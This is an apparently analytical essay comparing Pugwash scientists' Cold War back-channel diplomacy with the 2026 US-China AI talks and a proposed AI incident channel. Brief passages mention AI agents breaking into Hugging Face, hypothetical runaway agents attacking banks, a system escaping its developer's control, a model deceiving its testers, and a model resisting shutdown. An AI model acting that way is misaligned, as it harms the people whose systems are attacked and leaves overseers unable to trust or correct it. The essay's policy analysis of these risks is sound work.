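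That dispute also shows how informal talks can go wrong. Khrushchev believed that Americans had told his representatives that a few inspections would be enough. Wiesner had apparently suggested to a Soviet scientist that an offer of three or four inspections could open the bargaining, and the Soviet side may have taken this as the number the Americans would accept. Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor carrying messages between the two leaders, that he had been made to look foolish. Unofficial participants can explore ideas more freely than diplomats, but their listeners may not know whether they speak for their government.

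Pugwash members made a more ambitious effort in June 1967, when they met in Paris and discussed how to end the Vietnam War. Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist active in Pugwash, agreed to go to Hanoi with Raymond Aubrac, a former leader in the French Resistance. Aubrac was a friend of Ho Chi Minh, the president of North Vietnam, who had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946. In July the two men met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who told them that talks could begin if the United States stopped bombing the North, and that it need not announce the halt.

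Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant, passed this on to Washington, which code-named the channel PENNSYLVANIA. In August Johnson's government replied that it would stop the bombing if doing so led promptly to productive talks, and that it would assume North Vietnam would not take advantage of the pause. But American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily in the days before the message arrived. The North Vietnamese refused to let the two men return, called the offer an ultimatum and broke off contact in October. By then Johnson had made the same offer in a public speech. Formal talks began in May 1968, after he had stopped the bombing of most of the North.

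The two Frenchmen delivered the messages accurately, and Hanoi had good reason to trust Aubrac. They failed because Hanoi judged American intentions more by the bombing than by their message. A private messenger cannot make an offer believable while his government appears to be doing the opposite. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers" during both the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but finds that the conferences had limits as a forum.

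### What the critics said

Soviet participants could not speak freely. Their government decided who could attend, gave them instructions beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Spencer writes that they always brought an "interpreter", who watched them openly and sometimes changed what they had said. The physicist Peter Kapitza, who had defied Stalin, attended only one meeting in the first decade. Andrei Sakharov, the most famous Soviet dissident, could not attend any until Mikhail Gorbachev freed him from exile in 1986.

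Rotblat told a story that partly answers this criticism. In 1960 the Soviet government wanted Pugwash to take part in a disarmament congress in Moscow, and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally presented the request. Rotblat opposed it because he thought the congress was propaganda and that taking part would discredit Pugwash in the West. The committee turned the request down, and Topchiev then took Rotblat aside and thanked him. If Rotblat remembered this correctly, a Soviet participant could follow orders in a meeting and still say what he thought in private. The close supervision also helped anyone trying to influence Moscow, because someone would report what the Americans had said.

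The Americans were not entirely independent either. Some kept in close touch with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one government advisory board to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

American conservatives suspected that Pugwash served the Soviet Union. A conservative magazine called the meetings the "Hogwash Conferences", and then in 1961 a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical study of them. The critics' best evidence was Cyrus Eaton, the steel and railway magnate who had paid for the first conference at his house in Pugwash. He had compared the FBI to the Gestapo in a television appearance, and in 1960 the Soviet Union awarded him the Lenin Peace Prize. When Khrushchev proposed complete disarmament in 1959, Eaton urged the scientists to endorse it immediately. Rabinowitch refused because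 he thought that supporting either side's proposals would destroy the conferences' value, and the Pugwash committee soon distanced itself from Eaton.

The missile defence case also counts against the suspicion, because Soviet officials adopted an American argument. Spencer thinks the West generally influenced the East more than the other way round. But an American who expected missile defence to work could still complain that the scientists had helped Moscow stop a programme in which the United States was ahead.

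Zaidi's *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, which draws on Eaton's papers as well as Rotblat's, suggests that the scientists' official history of Pugwash was partly a response to their break with Eaton. In June 1960 the committee decided to correct the impression that Eaton had founded the movement by "writing a true history of Pugwash". Its members credited the idea to scientists and reduced Eaton's part to money and hospitality. They were right that Russell and his colleagues had planned the first conference and set its agenda. But the conference also closely followed the pattern of the gatherings Eaton had held for intellectuals at Pugwash since 1955, which mixed private discussions with boat trips and croquet. A reader of the scientists' history might think that scientific training alone made the talks work, when some of the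 credit may belong to Eaton's hospitality.

Kraft and Sachse are also sceptical of the founders' claim that scientists could put aside their national loyalties. They call it a myth, but a useful one, because it gave people a reason to attend and to keep talking after quarrels. National loyalties often showed, as at the conference in Vermont in September 1961, shortly after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

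Historians outside Pugwash have since checked parts of the story in Soviet archives, but influence is difficult to prove because the organizers preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and many government records remain secret. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a conversation that year, records that Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, with little direct evidence of what scientists told Soviet leaders about missile defence. The Pugwash conversations depended on secrecy, so a lack of records is weak evidence either way.

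There is also a selection problem, as with the studies of failed deterrence, since historians have examined missile defence closely because it looks like a success.

### When the channel worked

Four things seem to have helped in the missile defence case, though they may not have been enough without Soviet leaders who already wanted an agreement.

1. *Shared technical knowledge.* Soviet physicists could work out for themselves whether decoys would defeat a defence. They did not have to trust an American's motives in order to check his calculations. In Vietnam, by contrast, Hanoi had to judge whether Washington was sincere, and no calculation could settle that.
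2. *Access to leaders.* Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had the standing to take an argument to the people who made decisions. Soviet scientists without such connections could have been just as convinced and made no difference.
3. *Continuity.* More than eight years passed between the conference in Udaipur and the treaty. The head of the Soviet delegation did not accept the argument the first time he heard it, and the Americans had further chances to persuade him because the meetings continued through the crises of the 1960s.
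4. *Discretion.* Soviet scientists could consider an American idea without appearing disloyal in the newspapers. They also needed some way to know when an American was speaking only for himself, as the confusion over inspections showed.

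## How Washington and Beijing talk about AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and in September their governments agreed to hold regular talks about it and warn each other of serious incidents. So the Cold War complaint that rivals neglect to talk no longer applies in its simplest form. It is harder to tell whether the two governments are learning anything from each other, or whether a warning would arrive in time.

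### From Geneva to Washington

Xi and Joe Biden agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to a chronology from Fudan University. Their officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington wanted a specialized discussion of AI risks, while Beijing also saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

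The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office. But when he met Xi in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine, so neither had to give up much, and they offered no way to verify the agreement. Still, they had publicly ruled out something that each country's military might have suspected the other of considering.

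The subject returned after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's skill at cyberattacks made both governments more concerned about AI, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments should hold talks on AI. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) expected these to be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

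The talks in New York on 20 September were part of a round of trade negotiations. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke for the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Unlike the Geneva talks, the New York talks had matching delegations, but their leaders were specialists in tariffs.

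### Two versions of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced two official texts. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026) quotes and summarizes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua published the Chinese text in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

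| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the phrase does not appear in the Chinese version. The difference could be harmless if Washington simply means AI, but researchers normally use the term for systems far beyond human ability. If an ordinary open-weight model helped criminals break into banks, a Chinese official could reasonably call this an AI incident, while an American official who wanted to avoid reporting it could say no superintelligence was involved.

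Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That limit would exclude trivial cases, but these threats are also the ones governments have the strongest reasons to keep secret.

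The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the American fact sheet appeared, China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026).

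This disagreement need not stop them from setting up an incident channel. Washington and Moscow installed their hot line in 1963 while they disagreed about almost everything else. The disagreement could be more of a problem for talks about testing. If American and Chinese experts agreed on a good way to test a model, Beijing might want to propose it to the UN, and an American official who feared that outcome might prefer no agreement.

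Wang has also used language that the Cold War critics would have liked. After the summit he said a fair relationship meant rejecting "a zero-sum game" and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead, because a country whose best models trail the leader's has an obvious interest in persuading the leader not to seek an advantage.

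### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

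The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in three ways. In comments that AsiaOne published, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A drone that picked its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the other two. Giving an officer five seconds to approve a machine's plan might satisfy all three.

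The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control and does not mention a military agreement. Beijing may have accepted a principle and not thought it worth announcing, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed on minimum safeguards, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Until the two governments publish the same text, a general in either country would find it hard to know what his president had promised.

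It is also unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither his remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account gave a date or a list of delegates for a separate session. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

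It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and neither he nor the Chinese government announced after Shenzhen that it was working. The American and Soviet governments had their hot line running about ten weeks after they agreed to it, but their task was easier because they needed only a reliable cable and already knew what kind of emergency it was for.

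### The unofficial talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the meetings most like the early Pugwash conferences. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists two, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In Beijing they recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. They also proposed red lines, including bans on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, or that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own.

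These scientists have the technical knowledge that made Pugwash useful, and some have access to leaders. Xi publicly answered a letter from Yao in June 2024. But nobody has to observe their red lines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they came close to crossing one, and no government had to report the incident to another. The scientists also publish joint statements, whereas Pugwash did its most useful work in private.

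The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run another group, a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, for seven years, and its strength is private conversation. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. According to Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026), the group can explore new problems before governments have settled their positions. It was discussing military AI well before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with the group having influenced the statement but doesn't prove that it did. Historians of Pugwash needed decades and some Soviet archives to get much further with a similar question.

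Other groups have wider agendas. In a consensus document from an October 2025 dialogue, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations, both delegations accepted that AI creates systemic risks "that no single country can address alone" (NCUSCR, 2025). A Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. It included officials from Chinese government agencies, Chinese think tanks and the Asia Society, an American organization, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The delegates were due to discuss political trust, trade and technology on the same day, which must have left little time for the details of AI safety.

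### Why AI is harder to discuss than missile defence

The official talks have better access to leaders than Pugwash had, since Bessent and He can speak directly to their presidents, but they have less technical knowledge. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society argues that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. The United States has some of this expertise in CAISI, which tests Chinese models. But a finance minister can't settle a disagreement about a test result by himself, just as Alexei Kosygin couldn't have worked out by himself whether decoys would defeat a missile defence.

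Companies own much of the best knowledge about AI. A physicist at Pugwash could argue against missile defence using published science, but an American researcher trying to convince a Chinese colleague that a new kind of model deceives its testers might have to share an unreleased model, which the American's employer would forbid. Open-weight models partly solve this problem because researchers in both countries can download the same model, run the same tests and compare results. Talks could start with these models, although the most dangerous abilities may appear first in models that only their developers can examine.

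AI systems are also hard to count. Missile negotiators could agree on what a launcher was, and satellites could find launchers. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours, and two good tests of its abilities can give quite different results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the September talks to start with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Agreeing on terms would be slow but useful, because two governments can't report the same events if they have different names for them.

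Definitions also go out of date. Suppose negotiators define a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, and better methods then cut the computing power needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year. After eight years, about as long as it took to get from Udaipur to the missile defence treaty, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with about one six-thousandth of the original computing power. Any limit on AI would therefore need a procedure for revising it, so the talks would have to continue.

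The talks' biggest weakness so far has been their lack of continuity. Twenty-eight months passed between the meetings in Geneva and New York, in which time companies invented reasoning models and put large teams of AI agents to work. Governments have let other channels lapse as well. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. People who have met a dozen times are more likely to answer each other's calls and to know whether to believe each other.

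### What a warning would have to contain

An incident channel has a Cold War precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Officials could apply this rule easily because a possible nuclear explosion is hard to confuse with anything else. But an AI system that has escaped its developer's control might look like an ordinary software fault or a foreign attack for days.

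Suppose American AI agents start attacking computers at Chinese banks. A useful warning from Washington would have to contain most of the following:

| Contents of the warning | Why Beijing needs it | Why Washington might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and targets | To find the attack on its own networks | It shows how closely Washington can watch Chinese networks |
| Who was running the agents, and for what | To rule out a deliberate attack | Proof might require a company's private records |
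| What the model can do | To judge how far the damage could spread | The model may be secret and better than Beijing thinks |
| How the agents got in | To close the same gap elsewhere | The method would also work against American banks |
| Whether they are still running, and how to stop them | To limit the damage at once | It amounts to admitting loss of control |

The Chinese government would have similar fears if it were writing the same message. It might also have to explain why a company had lost control of a system despite Chinese rules meant to prevent this, and Chinese officials tend to report bad news cautiously even to their own superiors.

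A bare denial won't help much, since a government that had ordered the attack might send one too. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the attack on the banks. They expect a warning after 80 per cent of real accidents and a false one after 50 per cent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, they should lower their estimate only to about 21 per cent. If it comes with detailed records of what the agents did, which Washington could forge after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate should fall to about 3 per cent. Washington would be most reluctant to share these records, even though they are the most persuasive part of the message.

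On the same assumptions, Chinese officials should raise their estimate to about 52 per cent if no warning comes. But Washington might be silent only because the company hadn't yet noticed the problem, or was still asking its lawyers what to tell the government. Beijing might take this delay as a sign of guilt, whereas it would read little into it if there were no channel. A government that sets up an incident channel therefore also needs to require its companies to report incidents quickly, and it needs to tell the other side about companies it doesn't control well.

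Governments could reduce these fears by splitting the warning in two. The first part could go out within minutes and contain only the targets, a denial of intent and the name of someone to call. The technical details could follow once engineers had fixed the flaw that the agents used, much as software companies already keep the details of newly found flaws private until customers have had time to install a fix.

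It also matters who answers the AI channel. The people who negotiated it work in finance and trade, but the military might be the first to detect an attack by runaway agents. In the September agreement, the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and CBS News reported that the governments would speed up this work. If the military and AI channels are not connected, a general could be preparing a response to an attack that a finance official has just learned was an accident.

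Chinese experts have asked for some of the same things. One quoted in *China, US launch AI dialogue* wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, and to focus on grave dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. But she says China would not accept a passive role in systems "defined unilaterally by the US". So it is important for the two countries to define "incident" jointly, even if an American definition would be ready sooner. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, attributes part of the problem to China, which has published no clear agenda of its own and so leaves Washington to propose most of the topics. It cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the two governments to keep in touch.

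### The case against talking

American sceptics worry that China will use the talks to get something else, above all relief from chip controls, and some Americans do recommend such a trade. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in return for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. A sceptic can reply that China also needs protection from runaway AI and shouldn't be rewarded for accepting it. If Washington makes such a trade once, Beijing also learns to expect something in return for every later safety measure. Holding the talks inside trade negotiations increases this danger.

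Triolo has the opposite worry. He doubts that safety talks can survive if the United States also tightens controls and describes Chinese progress as theft, as Anthropic's paper on American leadership recommends. Events in November give some evidence against both fears. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on advanced chips on Monday 16 November, and Xi still met Trump that Thursday and asked for more coordination on AI safety. China did not get relief from the controls in exchange for talking, and it did not withdraw when they became stricter. But a summit has many purposes, and a working group on AI alone would be easier to cancel.

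Talks can also give away secrets. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, thinks the United States would gain from this. She told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and that a country that refuses to talk gives up the chance to understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument should appeal to Americans who care only about competition. But Chinese officials can read it too, and if they believe that American delegates have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know little or have orders to say little.

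The United States has more to lose from an open discussion of how to build models, because its companies are ahead. Discussing how to test models would help Americans too, since they benefit when Chinese models are better tested. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them. Discussing tests still carries some risk, because a list of the abilities that American testers fear most could show an army what to build. The delegates could start with dangers that neither army wants, such as a model that resists being switched off.

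China also has people who are sceptical of the talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in July. They expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced, and more came in November. Both countries have people who see the other's interest in talking as a trick or a sign of weakness.

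Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue depends on "mutual interest" and that quarrels over other issues have constantly held it back. He does not claim that the two governments trust each other. This is a good reply to sceptics who think talks require trust, but it applies better to some subjects than to others. Both governments have a selfish reason to report a runaway system truthfully, because the other might otherwise mistake it for an attack, but they don't have the same reason to be truthful about their military AI.

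The remaining worry is that a government could keep its rival talking while it catches up, as the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it. This objection is weak for now because neither country has agreed to slow anything down during the talks, and American companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. It would be much stronger if Washington postponed a safety law or a chip rule to protect the talks, or accepted a limit on superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to inspect the other side's data centres.
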